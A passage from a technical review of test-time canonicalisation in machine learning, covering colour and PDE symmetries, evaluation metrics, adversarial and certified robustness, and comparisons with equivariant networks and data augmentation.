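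### Colour and contrast

A coloured light roughly multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by three positive numbers. These multiplications form a group, and division undoes each one. Singhal and colleagues varied the ratios between the channels over a roughly sevenfold range. To change contrast, they scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raised them to a power γ between 0.14 and 7.4. Raising the result to the power 1/γ restores the original values.

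The inverse is less exact once a program rounds the values. With γ = 7.4 and the usual 256 brightness levels, every pixel below about 43% of full brightness rounds to black, and no later step can separate those pixels.

Singhal and colleagues tested FoCal on colour and contrast changes, using CLIP on CIFAR100 and ImageNet. It raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 points for colour and 4.1 points for contrast. The gains were largest for the most extreme changes, at nearly 15 points for colour and 12 for contrast. The search used 35 energy evaluations per image for colour, which took 5.2 seconds, and 12 for contrast, which took 1.2 seconds.

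Methods trained specifically for colour correction estimate the colour of the light much more accurately than FoCal. The usual measure of error is the angle between the estimated and true colours, treated as directions in red-green-blue space. FoCal's median error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 degrees for a supervised method that Jonathan Barron and Yun-Ta Tsai published in 2017. FoCal was more accurate than the simple "gray world" rule, which assumes that the average colour of a scene is gray and had an error of 9.97 degrees.

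The gap is partly due to a difference in aim. FoCal searches for typical lighting, and a candlelit dinner typically looks orange, so turning the tablecloth white does little to lower the energy. The orange cast does no harm if the only goal is to recognise the table. For matching paint or judging skin colour, the supervised method is the better choice.

Colour can also distinguish one class from another. A lemon under green light may look like a lime, just as an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

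### Day, night and a moving camera

Singhal and colleagues' other two experiments are exploratory, and neither measured whether a classifier became more accurate.

For the first, they used a relighting model to render 2,000 street scenes by day and by night. The CLIP energy, with "street" as its only class, was lower for the day version 91% of the time. They also blended day and night images inside a diffusion model, and the lowest energies were mostly close to the day end. So lower energy usually indicates daylight, but a real night photograph has no day version. A generator would have to produce one, including whatever the darkness hides, which would be dangerous if a car relied on the result.

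In the second experiment, a virtual camera moved freely through eight 3D scenes to find the view with the lowest energy. It tended to end up upright and facing a prominent object, though it sometimes failed. The search took about four minutes per scene, and Singhal and colleagues call it preliminary and not yet fully reliable. Its advantage over TRELLIS is that a robot moving a real camera would actually observe the far side of the mug.

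### Symmetries of the heat equation

A partial differential equation describes how a quantity changes in space and time. The heat equation, for example, governs the temperature u at position x along a rod at time t:

u_t = ν · u_xx

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. On the right, u_xx is the curvature of the temperature profile, so peaks cool and dips warm up, and ν sets how fast this happens.

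A Lie point symmetry is a transformation of x, t and u that belongs to a continuous family and turns every solution of the equation into another solution. The heat equation has several:

- Multiplying all temperatures by the same positive number. A rod that starts three times as hot stays three times as hot at every later moment.
- Stretching x by a factor of 2 and t by a factor of 4. A bump that is twice as wide takes four times as long to spread out.
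- Replacing x with x + εt and multiplying u by exp(-(ε²t + 2εx)/4ν), for any number ε. This is much harder to guess.

Together with shifts in space and time and a more complicated family, these form a group with six parameters. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* gives an explicit formula for the inverse of each member. Transformations in the more complicated family replace t with t/(1 - εt), which is undefined at t = 1/ε, so they work only over part of the time axis.

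### Moving a solver back into its training range

A neural solver such as DeepONet takes a starting state and a list of points in space and time, and returns the solution at those points. It is fast, but reliable only for the kind of starting state it was trained on. Canonicalisation looks for a symmetry g whose inverse brings the starting state and the points as close as possible to the training range. The solver runs on the transformed problem, and g maps its answer back.

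The energy is simply the distance from the training range. Whoever trained the solver knows that range, so no second model is needed.

In *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, one solver learned the heat equation with ν = 0.1 from the single starting state sin(2x). If the new starting state is 3 sin(2x), the canonicaliser divides it by 3. For the rescaled problem, the correct temperature at the first peak after one unit of time is e^(-0.4) = 0.67, and multiplying by 3 gives 2.01 for the original problem.

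When the symmetry involves x or t, the points where the solution is needed also move. Burgers' equation, u_t + u·u_x = ν·u_xx, is a simple model of a fluid with speed u. Adding 0.2 to every starting speed produces the same flow seen from a moving frame. To find the speed at x = 0.7 and t = 1, the program subtracts 0.2 from the starting speeds, uses the solver to find the speed at x = 0.5 and t = 1, and adds 0.2 to the result.

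Kim and colleagues compared four searches on these two equations. The errors are presumably relative (the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution), as in *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, so an answer of zero everywhere would have an error of 1. "Augmented" means the solver's training data included transformed problems.

| Method | Heat | Heat, augmented | Burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
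| Solver alone, untransformed inputs | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Solver alone, transformed inputs | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.867 |
| FoCal's search | 1.948 | 1.000 | 0.202 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.565 | 0.247 | 0.739 |
| LieLAC | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.187 |
| TIED | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.178 |

TIED lowers the error from 0.690 to 0.043 on the heat equation and from 0.867 to 0.178 on Burgers' equation. These errors are still about 4 and 10 times those on untransformed inputs. TIED's lead over LieLAC on Burgers' equation is within the error margins. Both methods took 30 seconds or less for each test, while FoCal's search took 7.5 to 17 minutes and Langevin sampling took at least an hour.

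On the heat equation, the ordinary solver with TIED had a lower error than the augmented solver alone (0.043 against 0.081). Augmentation also nearly tripled the error on untransformed inputs.

FoCal's search gave larger errors on the heat equation than no canonicalisation. One likely reason is that a poor choice of g can magnify the solver's errors, a risk that doesn't arise with labels or masks. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor in the third symmetry is about 0.05 at x = 6 and t = 0. If the canonicaliser multiplies the input by this factor, it has to divide the output by it, which makes any error there about 20 times larger.

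The tests may also be easier than the size of the groups suggests. In *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, the transformed heat problems differed from the training problem only in amplitude, which one could correct by dividing by the maximum, and the transformed Burgers problems differed only by the 0.2 offset. Kim and colleagues list the full symmetry groups as their test transformations, but say that they closely followed the set-up in that paper.

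### Boundary conditions and a larger solver

A symmetry of the equation isn't always a symmetry of the whole problem. The heat solver assumes that the two ends of the rod have the same temperature, as if the rod were a ring. Multiplying by an exponential in x breaks this condition, so the solver can't handle the transformed problem. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* names such built-in boundary conditions as a main obstacle to using these symmetries with existing solvers.

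It also tests Poseidon, a large pretrained solver, on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two mixed substances separate. The symmetries are shifts and rotations of a square region, whose boundary allows only the four rotations in C4. The training range was hard to describe by hand, so the energy came from a variational autoencoder and a second learned term. The errors are in units of 0.0001.

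| Model | Original inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 6.93 | 75.76 |
| Poseidon, canonicalised | 16.69 | 29.19 |
| Poseidon fine-tuned on canonicalised data, canonicalised | 10.23 | 11.34 |
| Poseidon fine-tuned with augmentation | 8.41 | 8.50 |

Without fine-tuning, canonicalisation cut the error on shifted inputs by more than half but more than doubled it on the original ones. It lowers the average error only if more than about 17% of the inputs are shifted. Of the three remedies, augmentation gave the lowest error on both shifted and original inputs. However, the fine-tuning on canonicalised data used only 100 simulated runs, which may matter when simulations take a lot of computation.

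Both approaches require someone to know the symmetries. *LieDiscover* (2026) instead recovers them automatically and uses them to create extra training data for a solver. A canonicaliser could also use the recovered symmetries, if they are accurate enough to map the answer back.

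## Testing a canonicalised model, including against an attacker

Testing Poseidon, the pretrained equation solver, only on shifted inputs would have made canonicalisation look like a clear success and hidden the drop in performance on the original inputs. Other failures are just as easy to miss, so evaluating a canonicalised model requires several metrics.

### A test procedure

The test starts from labelled inputs in the usual pose. The tester makes several copies of each with known transformations, such as the eight rotations in C8, and runs both the unmodified network and the canonicalised system on all of them. Seven measures are worth reporting:

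1. Accuracy on the original inputs. A drop below the unmodified network shows the harm done to inputs that needed no help.
2. Average accuracy on the transformed copies. This shows the benefit, but not whether the remaining errors come from the canonicaliser or the network.
3. Agreement, the share of pairs of copies of the same input that get the same label. This reveals inconsistent canonical forms. It needs no labels, so it also works on data from actual use, but a system that is consistently wrong scores 100%.
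4. Accuracy and error of the estimated pose. These expose a canonicaliser that picks wrong poses which the network happens to tolerate, and which a different network might not.
5. Distance from the best energy found. This separates a search that missed a low energy from an energy that is lowest at the wrong pose.
6. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the system is right on every copy. This shows how many inputs have at least one pose that fails.
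7. Time per input, including the slowest inputs. A gate lowers the average, but an input that it sends to the search still waits for the whole search.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a system classifies every image correctly at six of the eight rotations in C8. Its average accuracy is 75%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero, because every image is misclassified at two rotations. A second system classifies three quarters of the images correctly at all eight rotations and gives each of the others the same wrong label at every rotation. Its average and worst-case accuracy are both 75%.

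| Measure | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 75% |
| Agreement | 54–57% | 100% |

The eight copies of an image form 28 pairs. In the first system, the six correct copies form 15 agreeing pairs, and the two wrong copies add one more if they share a label. An exact canonicaliser always produces the second pattern. The first pattern means that copies of the same image reach the network in different poses.

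Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, found a case where average accuracy barely showed the benefit of canonicalisation. They took a PointNet classifier trained on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects and added a test-time canonicaliser that aligned each object using its principal axes. Average accuracy on rotated objects rose only from 72.4% to 73.0%, while worst-case accuracy rose from 35.9% to 73.0%.

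On images the two measures still differ, even for a canonicaliser that is exactly invariant in theory. Gandikota and colleagues measured the direction in which brightness increases, averaged it along two circles around the centre of each photograph, and turned the photograph until the average direction pointed up. They tested CIFAR10 photographs at 360 angles, one degree apart. The equivariant transformer in the table is related to the spatial transformer but works in coordinates suited to rotation.

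| Method | Original (%) | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0 | 40.1 | 1.3 |
| Canonicaliser in training and testing | 88.0 | 84.1 | 68.6 |
| Random rotations in training | 85.5 | 76.0 | 44.7 |
| Random rotations in training, canonicaliser in testing only | 79.3 | 69.3 | 52.2 |
| Spatial transformer | 83.7 | 78.9 | 54.0 |
| Equivariant transformer | 84.4 | 80.3 | 64.1 |

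The fourth row is the closest to test-time canonicalisation of a fixed network. Compared with the third row, the canonicaliser raised worst-case accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered the other two figures by more than 6 points each. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that those two figures fell because the network had never seen images interpolated twice, once to rotate them and once to undo the rotation.

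The interpolation method used to rotate the test images also affects the measured accuracy. When the canonicaliser was used in both training and testing, worst-case accuracy was 34.6% with nearest-pixel interpolation and 74.5% with bicubic interpolation, which is smoother. A worst-case figure for images therefore means little unless the interpolation method is stated.

FoCal is about 62% accurate on the "worst view" of each 3D object, but Singhal and colleagues ranked the views by the results of the classifier alone. The complete system may do worst on a different view, so its true worst-case accuracy over those views is at most 62% and probably lower.

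### Pose error and energy

An average pose error can come from many small mistakes or a few large ones. When FoCal used both energy terms, its average error was 13.5 degrees, all of it from the 10.5% of images it got wrong. Those images were therefore off by 13.5 / 0.105 ≈ 129 degrees on average, which is too far for small corrections around the chosen angle to fix.

For affine transformations, Schmidt and Stober measured the distance between the estimated and true transformation matrices. On traffic signs, a spatial transformer lowered this distance from 23.0 to 18.2, close to the 17.9 of their search method, ITS. But accuracy with the spatial transformer was only 31.5%, slightly below the classifier alone and less than half the accuracy with ITS. One possible reason is that a network can lower its average distance by predicting a compromise that leaves few signs upright.

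Matrix distance also penalises harmless differences, such as turning a printed H by 180 degrees. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by using the energy score from their search comparison. The score runs from 0 for the lowest energy that any tested method reached to 1 for the highest. Adding a better method to the comparison can change the other methods' scores, and a method can score 0 without finding the true minimum.

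On the TU Berlin sketches, the most accurate search ended furthest from the lowest energy, with a score of 0.69, so a low score isn't a goal in itself.

### How a test can flatter the method

A test most commonly favours canonicalisation by using only transformations from the set that the search tries. If both the test rotations and the candidates are the eight members of C8 (multiples of 45 degrees), one candidate always undoes the rotation, apart from interpolation and lost corners. Such a test never includes a photograph turned by 22.5 degrees, which would stay 22.5 degrees off even after the best possible correction. Drawing the test angles at random from the full circle brings in these intermediate rotations. A stricter test also goes somewhat beyond the search range and adds a kind of transformation that the search doesn't cover, such as a slight change of perspective.

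Tuning can leak the same information if the validation images have the same distortions as the test images, because the energy, layer and threshold are then chosen to suit those distortions. Tuning on one range of shears and scales and testing on another would show how much accuracy depends on using the same distortions for both.

Digital transformations also leave traces. Rotating a square image by 20 degrees leaves empty corners whose edges slope at 20 degrees, so a trained canonicaliser could infer the angle from the border without using the object. A gate can likewise detect rotated images from the blur that rotation adds. Quarter-turns are a useful control because they only move pixels. If a gate detects 45-degree turns much better than 90-degree ones, it may be relying on the traces.

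Resampling can also make a test too hard. *Training or Architecture?* (2021), an earlier study of the brightness-based canonicaliser, points out that a digitally rotated photograph is sampled onto the pixel grid twice, while a photograph of a rotated object is sampled only once. The best check is a set of photographs taken with a tilted camera.

The last problem is that a test set may have a different mix of aligned and transformed inputs from the one the model receives in use. Accuracy on a test set where every image is randomly rotated is a poor guide to accuracy in a service where one image in fifty is sideways. Reporting accuracy separately for aligned and transformed inputs lets readers calculate the accuracy for their own mix, but it doesn't show how well a gate handles inputs that are unusual for other reasons.

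The main published evaluations have these limits:

| Evaluation | Limits |
|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | The search and the tuning both used the test's kinds and ranges of transformation; no realistic mix of inputs |
| Singhal and colleagues | The candidates were exactly the test rotations; the video frames were ones on which the classifier did badly |
| Schmidt and Stober | The affine results cover transformed images only; no 9s among the digits |
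| Mondal and colleagues | Average accuracy over eight fixed rotations, with no angles in between |

These limits affect the absolute figures more than they affect comparisons between canonicalisers, because competing methods usually had the same advantages. They matter more when a canonicaliser is compared with using none.

### An attacker who chooses the transformation

Accidental transformations, such as the quarter-turn from a phone held sideways, occur whether or not the classifier can handle them, so average accuracy over realistic transformations is the right measure. An attacker tries many transformations and submits one that makes the classifier fail, so tests against an attacker should measure worst-case accuracy.

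*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) showed that small rotations and shifts can fool standard image classifiers. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml tested networks that were supposed to handle such changes. For each image they tried 775 combinations of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. This grid search found more failures than a gradient-based search did, and a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

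The results are for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

| Network | Original (%) | Worst case (%) | Worst case, random rotations in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5 | 18.9 | 82.6 |
| Spatial transformer | 95.6 | 36.7 | 79.3 |
| Equivariant transformer | 95.5 | 13.2 | 84.2 |

Without rotated training images, the equivariant transformer did worse than the standard network, even though it is designed to undo transformations. With rotated images, all three were within 5 points of each other. Training that also penalised different outputs for different versions of the same image brought a standard network to 92.7%, but Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using test-set accuracy.

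Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than regular ones. Yang and colleagues also found that equivariance helped on CIFAR10, but only a little. Without rotated training images, worst-case accuracy was 16.9% for an equivariant network and 9.5% for a standard one. Their equivariant network was equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections, while the attack used small angles.

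This attacker gains nothing from quarter-turns if the search over C4 is exhaustive, because all four versions of an image have the same canonical form. A randomised search over a continuous group is easier to attack. If it fails independently on 5% of attempts, an attacker who submits the same photograph at 36 angles will see at least one failure with probability 1 - 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because each rotated copy is still a different input to the search.

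The attacker can also use a transformation outside the group. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that moves pixels by smooth deformations that look realistic to people. A combination of rotation, scale and shear generally cannot undo such a deformation.

### An attacker who perturbs the energy

A canonicaliser also gives an attacker a second target. In the C4 example, the upright mug has an energy of 2, and the wrong view with the lowest energy has 6. Suppose a faint pattern added to the photograph raises the upright view's energy to 4.1 and lowers the wrong view's to 3.9. The canonicaliser then turns the mug on its side, and the network may misclassify it even if the pattern alone would not have caused an error.

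The pattern turns with the photograph, so the attack works from all four starting poses. The equivariance proof still holds for the altered photograph, so every copy ends up in the same wrong pose. Agreement therefore stays at 100%, and the attack can be detected only by measuring accuracy.

The choice of energy affects how much the attacker needs to know. FoCal's energy comes from CLIP and Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker could compute its gradients without access to the classifier. If the energy comes from the classifier's own logits, one perturbation can raise the logit of a wrong class in a wrong pose, which both lowers that pose's energy and supplies the wrong label. A trained canonicaliser is a small network with its own gradients, so ordinary adversarial methods apply to it directly.

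No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on the recent test-time methods. Singhal and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues didn't attack their own systems, and Schmidt and Stober tested random transformations. It is therefore unknown whether canonicalisation makes a network easier or harder to attack with small perturbations. It could make attacks harder, because undoing a rotation blurs fine patterns, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

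A tester can run three attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. The first targets only the classifier. In the second, which targets only the energy, the attacker picks a wrong pose and changes the pixels step by step to lower that pose's energy and raise the correct pose's. This avoids computing gradients through the whole search. The third attack combines both aims. If the second attack lowers the complete system's accuracy more than the first lowers the unmodified network's, the canonicaliser has become the weak point.

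### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists, but a certificate does, within stated limits. For C4, running the system on all four versions of an image shows whether it fails on any of them. For continuous rotation, testing in one-degree steps can't rule out every failure, because one may lie between two steps.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to certify a large network. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most frequent label. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, gives the standard guarantee. The label can't change if the total change to the input, measured as a Euclidean distance, is smaller than

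r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₀) - Φ⁻¹(p₁))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₀ is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning label, p₁ is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, r is 0.64.

The formula assumes nothing about the system inside, so it also holds for a canonicaliser whose output is discontinuous. But it covers only small changes to pixel values. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge 20 pixels long by one pixel changes 20 pixel values by 1 each, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.5, which is far outside the guarantee.

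Certificates for geometric changes therefore add the noise to the transformation instead. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) cites two earlier methods for certifying such changes, DeformRS and TSS. If the noise is a random rotation with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the shares are again 0.9 and 0.1, the same formula gives a range of 12.8 degrees. A canonicaliser that makes the label more stable should widen this range. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 23.3 degrees. The calculation assumes that two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. Interpolation makes this only approximately true, so a valid certificate has to bound the difference.

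If a system is exactly invariant, a certificate for one input can be extended to its transformed versions without extra computation. For example, if a C4-canonicalised classifier is smoothed with equal noise on every pixel, a radius certified for the upright photograph also holds for its three rotated versions, because quarter-turns only rearrange the pixels and the noise. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses invariance to tighten the guarantee. Its proofs use a canonical map, which sends every input to one representative of its orbit, to find the worst-case invariant classifier.

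A certificate could also cover the pose estimate alone. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certify models that predict a number instead of a class. On a rotation task with handwritten digits, using the model's gradients gave significantly tighter guarantees than the previous best method. For a canonicaliser, such a bound might show that no small perturbation moves the estimated angle by more than 5 degrees. The classifier would still need its own guarantee for inputs tilted by up to 5 degrees, and the estimate could be stable but wrong.

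Smoothing is also slow when each prediction includes a search. Certifying one image with 1,000 noisy copies and 60 energy evaluations per copy takes 60,000 evaluations, so a small trained canonicaliser is more practical here than a test-time search.

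## Accuracy and cost compared with equivariant architectures, augmentation and averaging

Data augmentation and equivariant architectures add work before a network is used, whereas averaging and test-time canonicalisation add work to every prediction. Which method takes the least work overall therefore depends on how many predictions the network will make. The amount of work should decide the choice only if the methods are similarly accurate.

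### How an equivariant layer works

An ordinary convolutional layer records each filter's responses in a feature map, which shifts when the image shifts. If the image is rotated by 90 degrees, a filter for vertical edges no longer responds to the same edges, so its map changes completely.

Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced group convolutions in 2016 to solve this problem. For C4, the first layer makes four copies of each learned filter, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and slides all of them across the image. Each filter produces four feature maps, one for each orientation. The copies share weights, so they add no parameters to the layer.

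Suppose a filter responds to edges that are bright on the right. Its three rotated copies respond to edges that are bright at the bottom, on the left and at the top. At one point on the rim of a mug, the four responses are (9, 3, 0, 0). Rotating the photograph 90 degrees clockwise moves that point to a new position, where the responses are the same numbers shifted by one place, (0, 9, 3, 0).

Each later layer receives four maps per feature, so each of its filters has four slices, one for each orientation. To compute the 90-degree output map, the layer rotates every slice by 90 degrees and shifts the slices by one place. Rotating the image by 90 degrees rotates and shifts the incoming maps in the same way, so at every layer a response moves from the 0-degree output map to the 90-degree one.

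The network pools over the orientations at the end. For a label, it takes the maximum or average over all positions and orientations, which is invariant because it doesn't depend on their order. For a mask, it pools over the orientations only, which leaves a single map that turns with the image. Pooling after the first layer would also give invariance, but it would discard the direction of every edge. The network could then hardly tell a normal mug from one whose handle was attached at 90 degrees to its usual direction.

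### What the extra maps cost

How much extra computation a C4 layer needs depends on what is held fixed in the comparison. An ordinary layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input features and 64 output features has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights and uses each one once per position. The table compares this layer with three C4 layers.

| Layer | Maps in and out | Weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|---|
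| Ordinary, 64 features | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| C4, 64 features | 256 | 147,456 | 589,824 |
| C4, 32 features | 128 | 36,864 | 147,456 |
| C4, 16 features | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |

The C4 layer needs four times as much computation with the same number of weights, or has a quarter of the weights with the same computation. For C8, the factor is eight. Rotating a filter by 45 degrees also requires interpolation, which makes the equivariance approximate. A continuous group has infinitely many members, so its layers must use a sample of them or a different mathematical representation.

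The factor can be larger in other designs. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), the equivariant transformer needs about 61 operations per weight for each unit of training data, compared with about 6 for a standard transformer.

### Why a pretrained transformer can't simply be given such layers

Mondal and colleagues write that the known ways of building equivariance into large pretrained models are hard to adapt to some architectures and require a lot of computation. A vision transformer, for example, is hard to make equivariant because it cuts a photograph into square patches, multiplies the pixels of each patch by learned weights, adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, and passes the results through many further layers.

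To be equivariant to C4 by construction, the transformer would need features in sets of four rotated copies, later layers that all treat the four copies alike, and position vectors that change with the image as it rotates. Ordinary training doesn't impose these constraints on the weights, so pretrained weights don't satisfy them.

Adding rotated copies of the patch filters isn't enough to make a pretrained network equivariant, because the next layer has no weights for the extra features. Averaging the weights that should be equal doesn't work either, because the average of a vertical-edge filter and a horizontal-edge filter detects neither kind of edge well. In both cases the network needs further training, which for a model such as CLIP or SAM could mean repeating much of the original pretraining.

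### Averaging over a group

Test-time augmentation over a whole group of n transformations gives an exactly equivariant model:

F(x) = (1/n) Σ g·f(g⁻¹·x)

where the sum runs over every g in the group. These n runs of the network are the main reason why Mondal and colleagues prefer canonicalisation for large models. In Panigrahi and Mondal's test, SAM took about two and a half hours to process the COCO photographs. Averaging over C4 would take roughly ten hours, while their canonicaliser added two minutes.

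Averaging has no such disadvantage against a canonicaliser that takes its energy from the classifier's own logits. An exhaustive search of C4 then needs the same four runs as averaging, because the run that gives a pose's energy also gives its prediction. The two methods differ only in how they use the results. Suppose a classifier assigns these probabilities to four poses of the mug:

| Pose | Mug | Bowl | Hat |
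|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Turned by 90° | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Upside down | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Turned by 270° | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

Averaging gives the label "bowl", while a canonicaliser that finds the upright view gives "mug". If the classifier were right at three of the four poses, averaging would probably succeed, but a canonicaliser could still pick the one bad pose. Averaging is safer when the classifier gets most poses right and the energy is unreliable. This fits the SI-Score results for ResNet-50, where averaging beat logit energy but did worse than nearest neighbours.

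Averaging works poorly when there are several kinds of transformation. For each input, Lindner and colleagues averaged over the input itself and seven random transformations of it. If good poses make up 5% of the search space, all seven transformations miss them 70% of the time. Even when one is good, it contributes only an eighth of the average. Canonicalisation with an OOD score was more accurate than this kind of averaging on the transformed versions of all four datasets.

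### Smaller frames and learned distributions

In 2022, Omri Puny and colleagues proposed averaging over a frame, a small set of transformations that depends on the input and moves with it. For a point cloud, the frame can come from its three principal axes. Each axis can point in two directions, which gives eight combinations. Four are rotations, and the rest include a reflection. For most clouds, averaging four runs can therefore replace averaging over infinitely many rotations.

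A canonicaliser amounts to a frame with a single member, and larger frames can likewise select poses unlike the training data.

A 2023 paper by Jinwoo Kim, also the first author of the TIED paper, replaced the fixed frame with a learned distribution. A small equivariant network proposes random transformations, and the method averages the main network's outputs over them. TIED could average its 64 results in the same way, but it keeps only the one with the lowest energy. Kim and colleagues prove that this choice preserves the equivariance of the distribution.

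### Equivariant fine-tuning

In 2023, Sourya Basu and colleagues proposed a compromise called equi-tuning, which applies the group average to a pretrained network and then continues training the averaged network. In the mug example, the average gives the wrong label, so training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "mug" at the sideways and upside-down poses.

The resulting network is exactly equivariant to the chosen finite group, and because training starts from pretrained weights, it should need much less data than an equivariant network trained from scratch. However, the network must run once per group member for each training example and each later prediction. That may be acceptable for C4, but not for a fine grid over rotation, shear and scale.

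### Accuracy against retrained networks

Lindner and colleagues made the broadest comparison of canonicalisation with retrained networks. The table gives their results for handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST) and for 3D objects (ModelNet10). The last row uses the best OOD score that needs no training.

| Method | EMNIST, original (%) | EMNIST, transformed (%) | ModelNet10, original (%) | ModelNet10, transformed (%) |
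|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant architecture | 84.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Data augmentation | 83.2 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| Canonicalisation, trained energy | 76.7 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
| Canonicalisation, no training | 64.4 | 56.1 | 60.6 | 59.6 |

On transformed inputs, canonicalisation without training is about 28 points behind the equivariant network on both datasets. It is also 24 to 26 points behind simple augmentation, so most of the gap comes from retraining rather than from equivariant layers.

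The equivariant networks' lead over augmentation is much smaller, at 1.8 points on transformed EMNIST and 3.9 on transformed ModelNet10. Even the EMNIST lead doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Lindner and colleagues trained the equivariant networks on augmented data too. The EMNIST network's architecture is designed mainly for rotations and reflections, so the network probably learned to handle shear and scale from the augmented examples.

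On transformed MNIST digits, augmentation reached 98.7% accuracy, just ahead of canonicalisation with the trained energy. The gap was larger on transformed TU Berlin sketches, where augmentation reached 40.7%, 9.5 points ahead.

### Where a canonicaliser beats an equivariant network

Mondal and colleagues found the opposite ranking on 3D objects. They compared equivariant "vector neuron" networks, the type that Lindner and colleagues used on ModelNet10, with canonicalised versions of two ordinary point-cloud networks, PointNet and DGCNN. The test objects were rotated arbitrarily in 3D. The first two columns give accuracy on ModelNet40, and the last two show how well the networks outlined the parts of objects in ShapeNet.

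| Method | PointNet, objects (%) | DGCNN, objects (%) | PointNet, parts (%) | DGCNN, parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 74.7 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 78.6 |
| Equivariant architecture | 77.5 | 89.5 | 72.4 | 81.4 |
| Canonicaliser, task loss only | 79.6 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
| Canonicaliser with prior | 84.3 | 90.2 | 82.6 | 84.3 |

The canonicaliser with a prior, which learns to reproduce the usual pose of the training objects, did best in every column. Its 0.7-point lead in the second column is within the error margins, but its leads with PointNet are large, perhaps partly because equivariant layers restrict what a network can compute. The ordinary PointNet scores 85.9% when objects turn only about the vertical axis, as in its training, and the equivariant version scores 77.5% on the same test. A canonicaliser uses the ordinary network and keeps most of its accuracy.

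This is consistent with the results on ModelNet10, because the canonicalisers worked very differently. Mondal and colleagues trained theirs on objects in a consistent pose. Lindner and colleagues searched for the pose with 60 evaluations, which is very few for three-dimensional rotation. Only about 0.75% of 3D rotations are within 30 degrees of the right one, so 60 independent random rotations have only a 36% chance of including one that close. In the plane, 60 evenly spaced rotations always include one within 3 degrees.

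Accuracy also depends on the energy function. In Lindner and colleagues' comparison on rotated ModelNet10 objects, the tree search ITS reached only 27.6% with logit energy, less than half the accuracy of their own method.

### TIED against specialised networks

TIED, the diffusion search over transformations, also beat networks designed for the transformations being tested. With the autoencoder energy, it reached 96.95% on affine-transformed digits, compared with 95.08% for affConv, a network built for affine transformations. On perspective distortions, it reached 97.43%, and a similar network called homConv reached 95.71%.

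These leads of less than 2 points are approximate, because Kim and colleagues copied the specialised networks' accuracies from the original publication and tested TIED on random subsets of 10,000 images from that publication's test sets. Their image tests also didn't include a classifier trained with augmentation. It might have been harder to beat, since Lindner and colleagues' augmented network reached 98.7% on digits with different distortions.

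Three differences help to explain why canonicalisation won here and lost by almost 30 points on EMNIST:

- **Energy.** With logit energy instead of the autoencoder, TIED was more than 12 points less accurate than affConv on affine distortions. Kim and colleagues also measured how far the restored digits were from the training images, using the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. It was 0.71 with the autoencoder and 5.05 with the classifier.
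- **Search effort.** With the autoencoder energy, TIED's search takes more than 400 times the 60 evaluations that Lindner and colleagues allowed.
- **Data.** MNIST has ten classes of simple, uniform images. EMNIST adds letters, and with them more pairs that a rotation can confuse, such as N and Z or M and W. A generative model of its images would also have more variety to learn.

No one has run TIED on EMNIST or Lindner and colleagues' method on the digits that Kim and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. Lindner and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that the energy and the data both matter a lot. Their trained energy came within 0.6 points of augmentation on digits, though it used about four times as many evaluations as their untrained scores. It stayed 6.5 points behind augmentation on EMNIST.

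### Combining canonicalisation with augmentation

Singhal and colleagues directly compared augmentation with FoCal in a small experiment on CIFAR10. They trained ResNet-32, a modest image classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on images with C8 rotations. Accuracy was 72% with augmentation, 72.1% with FoCal and 73.2% with both.

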